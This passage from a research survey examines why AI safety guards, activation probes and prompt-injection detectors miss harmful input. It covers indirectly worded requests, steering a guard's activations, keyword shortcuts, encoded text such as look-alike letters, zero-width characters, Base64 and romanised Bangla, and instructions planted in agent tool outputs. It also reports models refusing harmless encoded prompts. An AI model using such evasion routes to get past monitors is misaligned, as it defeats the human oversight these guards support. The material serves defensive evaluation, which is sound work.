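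A monitor can have a high AUROC while missing most of the harmful requests that the model answers. Suppose every harmful request outscored exactly 95% of harmless prompts. The AUROC would be 0.95, but a threshold that flags only the top 1% of harmless prompts would catch none of the harmful requests. Similarly, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on indirect requests but caught 22% of the ones Gemma answered. That AUROC also includes the requests Gemma refused, of which the probe caught 71%.

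Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a starker case from agents exposed to prompt injections. A probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the injection at least once in ten attempts. The threshold was strict because Gao allowed a false alarm in only 5% of cases, and the probe had up to ten chances to raise one in each case. Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases and calls the evidence insufficient, but with no detections in 38 cases, a true detection rate much above 9% is unlikely.

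Lowering the thresholds in the explicitness study let the guards catch more harmful requests, but they also flagged more harmless prompts. Even when Karne let each guard flag 10% of harmless prompts, the four guards missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average. WildGuard missed 39, while Llama Guard 3 missed 272. The results also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. With a second collection of real chats, the gap between refused and answered requests widened for every monitor, and the attention probe's ratio rose from 3.2 to 11.3.

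### Is an indirect request a milder one?

Karne graded each answer against the original request, instead of the softened version that prompted it, to test whether softening the wording had made the request less harmful. If it had, it would have been correct for Gemma to answer and for the guards to let the request through, but the answers should have failed as answers to the original request.

Two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two people read 200 of the answers alongside the original requests, without being told that the model might have seen a different wording. One judged that all 198 answers they rated gave usable help, and the other judged that 194 of 200 did. If anything, the automatic graders were too strict about rating an answer harmful.

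The indirect requests that Gemma refused might still have been more severe than the rest, and the guards might have caught them more easily for that reason. To check this, Karne split the requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guards pooled, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. This makes severity a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the categories are broad (one is "violence and weapons") and severity can still vary within each one.

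The grading shows that the answers were harmful, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks indirectly means harm. Uncertainty about intent may justify giving a request a slightly lower score, but it doesn't justify letting the request through, because if a novelist and a criminal send the same question, the criminal can use the answer just as well.

### Steering a guard's verdict

Karne looked inside both a guard and the model it protects to explain why they would miss the same requests. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each of a token's activations at a given layer of the model, and adding it to the activations shifts them along that direction. Researchers often find a direction by averaging the activations for a set of harmful prompts and subtracting the average for a set of harmless ones. How far a new prompt's activations lie along that direction is a rough measure of how harmful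 the prompt is.

The reading in Gemma fell by 3.8 standard deviations, on a scale set by ordinary chat prompts, between the blunt version of the 344 requests and the softer version that Gemma answered. This particular signal was less robust to rewording than *Beyond AUROC* had suggested such signals might be. A similar reading inside Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1 standard deviations on its own scale.

These are only correlations, so Karne intervened on Qwen3Guard directly. The guard processed half of the requests in their indirect and blunt versions. At eight of its layers, Karne subtracted the indirect activations from the blunt ones and averaged over requests:

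explicitness direction = average of (*h*(blunt) − *h*(indirect)),

where *h* stands for the activations. Karne then took the indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered, and added the direction to the activations of every token while the guard processed them. The text stayed exactly the same. A push of strength 1 equals the average distance that a request's activations move between its indirect and blunt versions.

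| Strength of push | Explicitness direction | Same, with the harm direction removed | Direction from harmless text | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% flagged | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

A full push raised the share of requests the guard flagged from about a quarter to all of them. Pushes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect, so the increase doesn't come from merely disturbing the guard.

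The direction from harmless text is the most informative of the four because it shows that what appears to be the guard's internal measure of harm also responds to bluntness. Blunt versions of harmful requests use more overtly harmful words as well as plainer ones, so the original explicitness direction could have been a harm direction, which the guard would have been right to react to. To rule this out, Karne repeated the calculation with 450 ordinary chat prompts, also rewritten at three levels of explicitness. The prompts contained no harmful requests, yet the direction computed from them took the flag rate to 96%. It also raised the guard's internal harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, slightly more than the original direction's 3.3.

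The experiment covers one guard and one kind of intervention, and Karne treats the result as consistent with the explicitness account, not as proof of it. Information about harm may be spread over several directions, so removing one may leave much of that information in place. Pushing every token at eight layers can also produce activations that no real text would cause. At twice the full strength, even random pushes began to damage the guard. Pushing harmless requests in the same way would be a useful further test, because it would show whether the direction amplifies existing signs of harm or makes the guard flag requests that have none.

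*When Refusal Looks Safe* reports a related result for guards that judge a model's replies. Suppressing a small set of internal components made these guards much less likely to judge a reply safe because it was worded like a refusal, and they largely kept their ability to recognise harm. In these guards too, the response to wording was at least partly separate from the detection of harm.

### Keyword bias in guards

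Earlier work had traced some of these habits to training data. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, ranked the words in WildGuard's training set by how strongly they go with each label. For a word *w* and a label *y*, their measure is

LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) · log(*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*)),

which is high when a word is common and also appears under one label more often than chance would predict. The strongest signs of a safe prompt were the marks of a question. The training set's harmless examples were typically questions and its harmful ones commands, so a guard could score well by telling the two apart.

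The researchers then gave WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard meaningless, random strings of words associated with harm. Both guards generally rejected longer strings more often. Words associated with safety had the opposite effect. When the researchers added such words to 683 harmful prompts, NemoGuard accepted as many as 135 of them, or 20%, although it normally misses about 6% of the harmful prompts in that benchmark. WildGuard showed only a small bias, accepting at most 20, or 3%.

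Tasawong and colleagues also tried to subtract the bias. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and deducted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original's. Fully correcting WildGuard for harm-associated words raised its precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, because those words had been causing correct detections as well as false alarms.

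Keyword bias probably accounts for part of the explicitness effect, because indirect requests avoid harmful vocabulary and can easily be phrased as questions. But it can't be the whole explanation, since WildGuard was trained on data that link questions with safety and still ranked indirect requests better than any other monitor Karne tested.

Other guards have similar trouble. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark of harms specific to Bengali culture, found that Llama Guard 4's flag rate fell from 92.5% to 51.5% when English prompts claimed an institutional research purpose. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a guard of the same name, and its error analysis lists indirectly phrased harm without harmful keywords among the prompts the guard missed. Some labels in the benchmark used there were also wrong, such as competitive business language marked as harmful, so a guard's apparent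 misses can include a few correct decisions.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes can have this problem too, even though a model's activations reflect much more than the presence of particular words. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to separate a harmful dataset from a harmless one. Accuracy was at least 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets but fell sharply on new harmful datasets. One probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 99.4% on familiar data but detected none of the harmful requests from HarmBench.

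A score of zero is worse than guessing, which suggests that the probe had learned a consistent rule that gave the wrong answers on this benchmark. The rule may have been based on grammar. The probe's harmful examples came from ForbiddenQuestions and its harmless ones from Alpaca, which consists largely of instructions. If the probe learned that questions are harmful and commands are harmless, it would classify a benchmark of harmful commands as harmless. This would be the reverse of the pattern in WildGuard's training data.

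Wang and colleagues tested whether the probes relied on shortcuts by replacing the harmful part of each request with something innocent and keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classed 63% to 92% of these innocent requests as malicious. After a language model paraphrased the innocent requests from two of the datasets, the error rate dropped to 17% or less. Simple classifiers that count words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. *The Illusion of Intent* reports a similar failure, with AUROC falling from 1.0 to below 0.10 once the most predictive words were removed.

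The underlying models did far better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful, and were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. This may be true, but the bread questions would have been a better test than the standard datasets they used, where a prompt's vocabulary usually reveals the answer.

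Karne's probes were trained on more varied data and did not collapse like this, but they still missed nearly four in five of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, help explain why. They tested 15 models on disguised harmful requests and on harmless ones that sounded alarming, such as a request for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model itself refused. At that threshold, the typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests, while Latent Guard, used as published, caught 23%. On every model, a classifier that only counts words and word pairs was better than Latent Guard at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones.

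Latent Guard normally uses the activations at the end of the user's request. When it used the last token before the model's reply instead, it caught 44%. On prompts that one model refused and another answered, each model's score at that token tended to follow its own behaviour, so the monitor was largely detecting the model's decision to refuse. Such a monitor is a poor safeguard against the model's mistakes, because wording that gets the model to answer also lowers the monitor's score.

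A probe may miss what the model misses for two reasons. Karne's explanation, that softer wording weakens the signs of harm, fits probes that use the end of the request. Probes that use the last token before the reply partly copy the model's decision. The 44% figure calls for some caution because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. When they audited 135 replies counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help, and many of the rest were partial answers or refusals phrased differently. Some of the monitor's extra catches were therefore requests the model had already declined. Karne's labels are more reliable because a language model judged each reply and people checked a sample.

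### Emotional tone and verse

Several well-known results on style concern the target model rather than classifiers. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, found that an emotional tone made unsafe answers more common across 16 models. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that verse weakened refusals in every model family tested. It also suggests that safety filters depend on features of ordinary prose, but the experiment did not measure this. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), models' refusals on two standard test sets depended largely on alarming vocabulary.

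None of this shows how a guard would classify the same texts. In Karne's study, Gemma answered the softer wording more often and the guards flagged it less often, and an emotional plea might have the same effect. The effect of verse is harder to predict. Few people write ordinary chatbot requests in rhyme, so a guard could be more likely to flag a poem than the same request in prose.

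## Encoded, symbolic and non-standard text

Some attacks change the characters or notation a request is written in while leaving the request itself unchanged. A guard may then miss the request because it can't read the text. Operators need to distinguish this failure from one where the guard read the text but misclassified it, because the two need different fixes.

### From look-alike letters to romanised Bangla

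Computers store every character as a number assigned by the Unicode standard. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look identical on screen but have different numbers, so a model receives different tokens for words that a person can't tell apart. Full-width letters (designed for use alongside Chinese and Japanese characters) and the bold letters in Unicode's mathematical alphabets also have their own numbers, but a reader can see that they look unusual. Invisible characters take up no space on the screen. Many of them have legitimate uses, and *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) notes that Indic scripts and some emoji need them to display correctly.

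Ciphers and encodings such as Base64 make a request unreadable until it is decoded. Mathematical and code-like notation keeps ordinary characters, and often ordinary words, but presents the request as a set, a logical formula or an unfinished program. Bangla speakers routinely write their language in Latin letters online, with no intent to disguise it, so a guard that treats all unusual text as suspect will penalise them for how they normally type.

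Chat models also have trouble with such text. Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues report in *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs* that it often got past the refusals of 14 models, though they counted unclear and unrelated replies as successes.

### Unread or unenforced

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, distinguish two ways a guard can let an encoded request through. Either its activations don't represent the harmful content, or they do and the guard still returns "safe". More training on verdicts could fix the second failure but not the first, because a better decision rule would have no representation of the harmful content to use.

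The researchers ran 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics through Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, in plain text and in 19 altered forms. They took two measurements from a single pass of each prompt through the guard. The first was the guard's verdict, based on comparing its scores for "unsafe" and "safe". The second was the score from a linear probe, which they trained on the guard's activations for the plain prompts and applied to the encoded prompts without retraining. This transferred probe mostly succeeds only if an encoded request produces activations like those of a plain harmful one, whereas a probe trained on encoded text could have learned any quirk that happened to separate the two groups. The researchers counted a prompt's content as represented if the prompt scored higher on the probe than 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding.

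Combining the two measurements gives four outcomes:

| | Guard blocks the prompt | Guard returns "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Content represented | Correct block | Enforcement failure |
| Content not represented | Reaction to something else, such as the format | Representation failure |

If the probe has no reliable signal for an encoding, the researchers call that encoding unmeasured rather than assume the guard failed to represent it. This happened often. The probe passed a standard significance test on 17 of the 19 forms for Llama Guard 3 and 12 for WildGuard, but on only three per guard after controls for prompt length, prompts the probe had already seen, and the sentence introducing the encoded text. One of the three, reversed word order, was included only as a check because it leaves every word intact. The other two were look-alike letters and text interleaved with invisible zero-width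 characters.

The rate of enforcement failures remained clearly above zero only for the zero-width text, at 8 per 100 harmful requests for Llama Guard 3 and 7 for WildGuard. Zhang and colleagues read these as lower bounds, because they trained the final probe on only half the prompts and it probably missed some content. But the threshold also inflates the figures, since a quarter of harmless prompts exceed it by design. WildGuard missed 29 of the 100 zero-width requests. If the probe couldn't distinguish those 29 from harmless prompts, about seven would still have counted as represented, matching the observed number. For Llama Guard 3, which missed 17, the same calculation gives about four, half the observed number. The evidence for an enforcement failure is therefore modest for Llama Guard 3, and WildGuard's result may reflect only the probe's error rate. The study is also correlational,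 so the content a probe finds in a guard's activations may play no part in the guard's verdict.

The block rates don't depend on the probe, and they vary widely:

| Form of the text | Llama Guard 3, harmful blocked | Llama Guard 3, harmless blocked | WildGuard, harmful blocked | WildGuard, harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 23% | 99% | 45% |
| Look-alike letters | 92% | 39% | 75% | 23% |
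| Zero-width characters | 83% | 29% | 71% | 23% |
| Words in reverse order | 65% | 29% | 73% | 29% |
| Full-width letters | 85% | 53% | 0% | 0% |

On requests written in full-width letters, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of the 100 harmful ones and WildGuard blocked none. Llama Guard 3 also blocked more than half of the harmless requests in the same letters, so it did not separate harmful from harmless requests especially well. The probe failed the controls for both guards, so it is unknown whether WildGuard represented the content of the requests.

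On the twelve ciphers and encodings, which included Base64 and Morse code, neither guard blocked more than 2 requests in 100. The guards may have been unable to read them, since one of the chat models closest to the two guards decoded no prompts in 12 of the 19 forms and the other decoded none in 14. But whether the guards could read the twelve has not been measured, and a linear probe could miss content that a guard represents in a more complicated way. Even better guards may not catch every encoded request, because a theoretical result that the paper cites rules out a perfect filter that runs much faster than the model it protects.

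In the remaining outcome, a guard blocks a prompt without representing its content, which would show that it reacts to the look of encoded text. The researchers found at most one such case per 100 on the forms that passed the controls, but they used a lenient threshold and a probe that had already seen the prompts in plain text. With the usual threshold and unseen prompts, the count rose to between 7 and 26 per 100, so the guards may still react to format to some extent.

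### Why harmless encoded text must be tested too

A high block rate on encoded attacks can mean either that a classifier recognises harm through the encoding or that it rejects everything in that encoding. Distinguishing the two requires testing harmless text in the same encoding. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four chat models in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, using the same 200 requests as the guard study and measuring refusals instead of guard verdicts.

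| Model | Plain, harmful refused | Plain, harmless refused | Look-alike, harmful refused | Look-alike, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

On look-alike text, Llama stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, yet a benchmark with only harmful requests would rank it as the safest of the four models. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 38% to 91% on harmful requests, but also from 1% to 63% on harmless ones. The same benchmark would measure only the first increase, which would look like a large improvement.

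The encoded prompts also came inside a template that announced the encoding and asked the model to work with it. To separate the template's effect from that of the characters, Zhang and colleagues put plain text inside the same template. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 10% to 83% with the template alone. Qwen's rose from 11% to 12% with the template, and reached 33% only with the look-alike letters. Someone who compared plain requests with encoded ones in a template would attribute both models' increases to the encoding, even though most of Llama's increase came from the template.

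The damage also depends on the encoding. With mathematical bold letters, Llama still partly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, refusing 59% of the former and 41% of the latter. Qwen did much better, refusing 86% of the harmful requests and 9% of the harmless ones. Mistral refused everything, but it couldn't read the letters at all.

Testing only harmful requests can hide progress as well as failure. The developers of Tülu 3 released versions from successive stages of its training. Between the first and last versions, refusals of harmful look-alike requests fell slightly, from 99% to 94%, while refusals of harmless ones fell from 79% to 48%. The gap between the two rates more than doubled, but a benchmark containing only attacks would have shown no improvement, or even a small decline. The two standard benchmarks for excessive refusal would also have missed the change, because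 neither contains encoded prompts.

These results are for small chat models, and a guard may respond differently. In the guard study, the sentence introducing the encoded text had only a small effect on how well either guard separated harmful from harmless requests.

### Counting characters per token

Unusual text also tends to take more tokens. A tokenizer has long tokens only for strings that were common in its training data, so it breaks encoded text into many short ones. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character passage that takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer. A simple cipher leaves the number of characters unchanged but raises the number of tokens to 294, so the content per token falls by more than half. At those rates, a 512-token window would hold about 2,450 characters of the plain passage but only about 1,070 of the ciphered one.

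Zychlinski and Kainan turned this into a filter. It divides the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens and flags the text if the result is below a threshold, which they set between 2.69 and 2.92 depending on the tokenizer. The plain passage averages 4.8 characters per token and the ciphered one 2.1. The filter adds almost no computation because the system has to tokenize the text anyway.

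They tested it on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and on five encoded versions of each. Accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.8% for every combination of encoding and tokenizer. For a given tokenizer, accuracy was identical for four of the five encodings, which suggests that the filter caught nearly all the encoded prompts and that the remaining errors were false alarms on plain ones. If so, its false-positive rate was between about 0.4% and 1.2%. That is respectable for plain English, but tool-using agents also regularly handle software logs, web addresses and tables of figures, which contain many rare strings and may trigger more false alarms.

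The filter works on fragments as short as about three tokens, so Zychlinski and Kainan also slide it along a text to find an encoded passage inside ordinary prose. Each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm, as it does for guards that scan a document in windows.

Even unencoded Chinese and Arabic text has few characters per token. To avoid flagging it, Zychlinski and Kainan add the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which was trained mostly on English. This tokenizer often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens, and each token, decoded separately, produces at least one character. The decoded pieces are therefore longer in total than the original text, whereas for text in Latin letters the two lengths are equal. The system can use this difference to identify the script and exempt ordinary Chinese or Arabic. The researchers did not try to detect encoded text in those languages.

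A filter of this kind measures how unfamiliar the strings are, so it can miss harmful content written in familiar ones. A request phrased as a set definition, a logical argument or a short program can consist almost entirely of common words and programming terms, with a normal number of characters per token. The same is true of a request with its words in reverse order. Notation full of rare symbols might trigger the filter, but it might also do so in a harmless proof. Zychlinski and Kainan tested only encodings that work character by character, so their accuracy figures don't apply to symbolic rewrites.

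### Perplexity filters

An older filter uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model typically gave the next token a probability of about one in a thousand. The filter flags any text above a threshold, or any text containing a window above it.

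*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) proposed perplexity filtering when the best-known automated attacks added strings of gibberish to a request. Nearly 90% of the strings from one such attack had a perplexity above 1,000, but the paper still called the filter "heavy-handed" when used on its own. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported that the filter worked extremely well on a gibberish attack but poorly on a readable one. It also warned of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which can be hard for a language model to predict even when they are harmless.

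Fluent attacks lack the unusual text that a perplexity filter detects. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a filter at five thresholds on 100 natural-language jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and found no detections in 3,000 records. Those records repeat the same 100 prompts for six target models, and a prompt's perplexity doesn't depend on the target, so the evidence is weaker than the number of records suggests. Still, with no detections among 100 prompts, a true detection rate above about 4% is unlikely.

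Perplexity alone is not a reliable sign of encoding. When Zychlinski and Kainan calculated it with three small models, the values for plain and encoded prompts overlapped. The two groups separated clearly only when they also measured characters per token. One likely reason for the overlap is that some encodings are repetitive, so a long run of ones and zeros looks nothing like English but each digit is easy to predict. Perplexity filters therefore remain useful mainly against the gibberish they were designed to catch.

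### Restoring plain text before classification

A system can convert unusual text back to plain text before passing it to the guard, instead of flagging it. For look-alike and invisible characters, this takes little processing time. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tested Unicode normalisation, which replaces variant characters with standard ones, and found that it mainly reduced zero-width attacks and added less than 0.5% to processing time. Standard normalisation also turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, so it would probably have made full-width text readable to WildGuard, although the guard study didn't try it.

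Cleaning text too aggressively can introduce new errors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) studied detectors of AI-written text, which the same tricks confuse. Removing zero-width characters restored 97% of documents exactly and cut one detector's rate of false accusations against human writers from 98.5% to 1%. For look-alike letters, a short table of 47 pairs worked better than Unicode's full list. The full list altered 15% of clean documents in one collection, compared with 3% for the short table, and raised false accusations on clean human text for four of nine detectors. *Reverse CAPTCHA* similarly warns against deleting every zero-width character and recommends targeting only the patterns that hidden messages use.

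Decoding Base64 text before classifying it greatly improves detection. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) looks for Base64 passages, decodes them, and passes the result to a small encoder and classifier. The guard caught 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts without the decoding step and all 100 with it. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the encoding caused the earlier misses. *DecipherGuard* (2025) also decodes before classifying. It stopped 94% of 18,790 prompts made with ten types of jailbreak, while the four existing guardrails it was compared with stopped between 29% and 57%.

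Decoding doesn't help against structured rewrites, which keep readable words but present the request in a different arrangement. At its default threshold of 0.25, Reflex-Guard caught none of 60 such rewrites. Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts, but they chose that threshold after seeing the attacks' scores. The harmless prompts were everyday requests in plain text, so the test can't show whether the lower threshold would flag harmless requests arranged like the rewrites. The paper's figures also conflict, because it gives most of the rewrites scores between 0.019 and 0.023, which are too low for the 0.03 threshold to catch.

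Code and formal logic have no fixed decoding rule, so a system needs a language model to restate the request in plain words. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with five guards and eleven attacks, five in text (set theory, formal logic, a classical language, Base64 and program code) and six in images. The guards blocked 97% of harmful requests in plain text but only 43% of the same requests inside a code template. After the model restated the code in a sentence or two, they blocked even fewer, 18% to 27%, because the summary lost details that had signalled harm. Llama Guard 3 was an exception before decoding, blocking 94% of harmful requests with or without the template. But the template also raised the share of harmless requests it flagged from 10% to 61%, so it was partly reacting to the format.

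The obvious remedy is to check both the original text and the restated version, and block the request if the guard flags either. Zhang and colleagues measured how often at least one of the eleven attacks succeeded against a vision-language model, and how often the whole system refused harmless prompts that sound sensitive:

| Guard and setup | Requests broken by at least one attack | Harmless prompts refused |
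|---|---|---|
| WildGuard alone | 77% | 48% |
| WildGuard, restated version | 68% | 62% |
| WildGuard, both versions | 43% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 66% | 29% |
| Llama Guard 3, restated version | 78% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, both versions | 49% | 36% |

For all five guards, checking both versions was safer than using the guard alone. However, none of the 30 combinations of guard, model and setup got the first figure down to 40% while keeping refusals below 70%. The harmless prompts came from a benchmark designed to provoke refusals, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Most of WildGuard's extra refusals from the restated version came from images. On text prompts, restating lowered its refusals from 79% to 68%.

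### The same language in another script

Romanised Bangla needs no decoding, because anyone who speaks the language and knows the Latin alphabet can read it. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, tested whether guards can. They presented each of 2,049 prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and in Bangla with some words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu. The table shows how many of the 1,351 unsafe prompts each guard passed as safe:

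| Guard | Bangla script | Mixed with another language | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The multilingual classifiers PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts when the text was in Latin letters as when it was in its native script. Mixing in words from another language made little difference, so the script mattered more than the vocabulary. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on romanised text, but it missed more than half of the unsafe prompts in every form.

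BanglaShield is a small encoder that Kabir and colleagues trained on all three forms. It sorts prompts into four levels of severity, and a score of 100 means perfect classification. A version trained only on Bangla script scored 87 on Bangla script and 39 on romanised text. A version trained only on romanised text scored 80 on romanised text and 45 on Bangla script. Training on one script evidently did little to help the classifier recognise harm in the same sentences written in the other, so it needed examples of each. Real romanised messages may be even harder to classify, because a language model produced the romanised prompts and people's own spellings vary more.

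BanglaShield's very low miss rates may also be partly due to a shortcut. Of the 698 safe prompts in the test set, 576 were customer complaints that the researchers made by inserting negative product reviews into fixed templates. The training data contained the same kind of complaints, so a classifier could do well by learning to label product complaints as safe and nearly everything else as unsafe. Harmless Bangla questions about crime, medicine or religion would be a stricter test.

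Romanised Bangla could also cause false alarms in a characters-per-token filter. Its words are rare in mostly English training data, so a tokenizer may split them into short pieces, as it does with enciphered text. The GPT-2 check would not exempt them, because it detects only that the letters are Latin. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test romanised text, so an operator with Bangla-speaking users would need to measure the false-positive rate on those users' messages before blocking any.

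## Data formats and the layout around an instruction

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates an agent's work with a bank, an office suite, Slack and a travel site. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns "Password updated.", and PIGuard, one of the encoder guards in the contract study, gives this harmless message the highest possible score, 1.00. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of how guards handle the text that agents receive from their tools.

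### What a tool output looks like

Tools usually return records, and software has to turn each record into text before a language model can process it. Programmers call this step serialisation. Here is one calendar entry in two common notations, JSON and then YAML:

```
{"title": "Team lunch", "day": "Friday", "guests": 6}

title: Team lunch
day: Friday
guests: 6
```

Each word before a colon is a key, and the text after the colon is its value. An attacker who can edit one value, such as the title, can plant an instruction there, while the rest of the record stays as the software wrote it.

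Records contain few full sentences and many labels and punctuation marks. Training mainly on prompts gives a guard few examples showing that such text is usually harmless, so incidental features can raise its score. In Liu's tests, for example, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. Testing it only on prose would have suggested that it raises almost no false alarms.

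These false alarms disrupt an agent's work. In a common setup, which *RAISED* (2026) also uses, the system replaces the entire flagged output with a notice that it has omitted the data, so the agent has to continue without the bill, calendar or search results it asked for. Liu therefore counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of the task's harmless outputs.

### Fifteen detectors on agent data

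To measure false alarms, Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, and so does τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.

Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the same calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu also tried a simpler search for the attack text, but AgentDojo's YAML breaks long text across lines, so the search labelled every output containing one common type of attack as harmless. Those labels would have turned correct detections into false alarms.

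AgentDojo includes its own attacks. For τ-bench, Liu put attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, in product names, which marketplace sellers write. The third test was BIPIA, an older benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors. The first three columns use each detector's default threshold, and the last three use a threshold set to give a 1% FPR on the column's benchmark.

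| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
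| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Horizon Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard caught nearly every attack on BIPIA but almost none on AgentDojo. Some harmless AgentDojo outputs, like the password confirmation, score as high as any attack can, so a threshold strict enough to let them through also lets the attacks through. At its looser default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs from the same runs. Its poor detection at strict thresholds isn't apparent from its AUROC of 0.83 on AgentDojo.

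Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the benchmarks agree on the ranking of detectors. It is 1 if two benchmarks agree about which detector is better in every pair, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if agreements and disagreements balance. For attacks caught, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, the two agent benchmarks. With only fifteen detectors, none of these differs significantly from zero, but a moderate true correlation is also possible. For false alarms, the correlation between the agent benchmarks was higher, at 0.67. An operator can therefore learn more from tests on someone else's agent about a detector's false alarms than about its ability to catch attacks.

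Two further judges, which also received the user's request, caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks.

### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for text from the benchmarks. The data contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. The 95.1% in the table comes only from attacks in the other half, none of which appeared in PIGuard's data. Including the attacks from the training half would have raised the figure only to 97.9%, so PIGuard had not simply memorised them.

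The training data also contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, and Liu does not report removing them from the test. PIGuard may have given these emails unusually low scores because they were in its training data, which would have made it easier to keep its false alarms at 1%.

InjecAgent's 62 attacks more directly test whether training on an attack's text helps PIGuard detect it. PIGuard had trained on 53 of them, but only as short prompts, never inside a tool output. When Liu planted the attacks in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Nine attacks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from training, but there was clearly no large one.

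By contrast, the developers of the Horizon Labs guard trained it partly on public datasets of instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no attacks copied from any of the three benchmarks in those datasets, yet the guard came first on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and that training on the specific attack strings matters much less.

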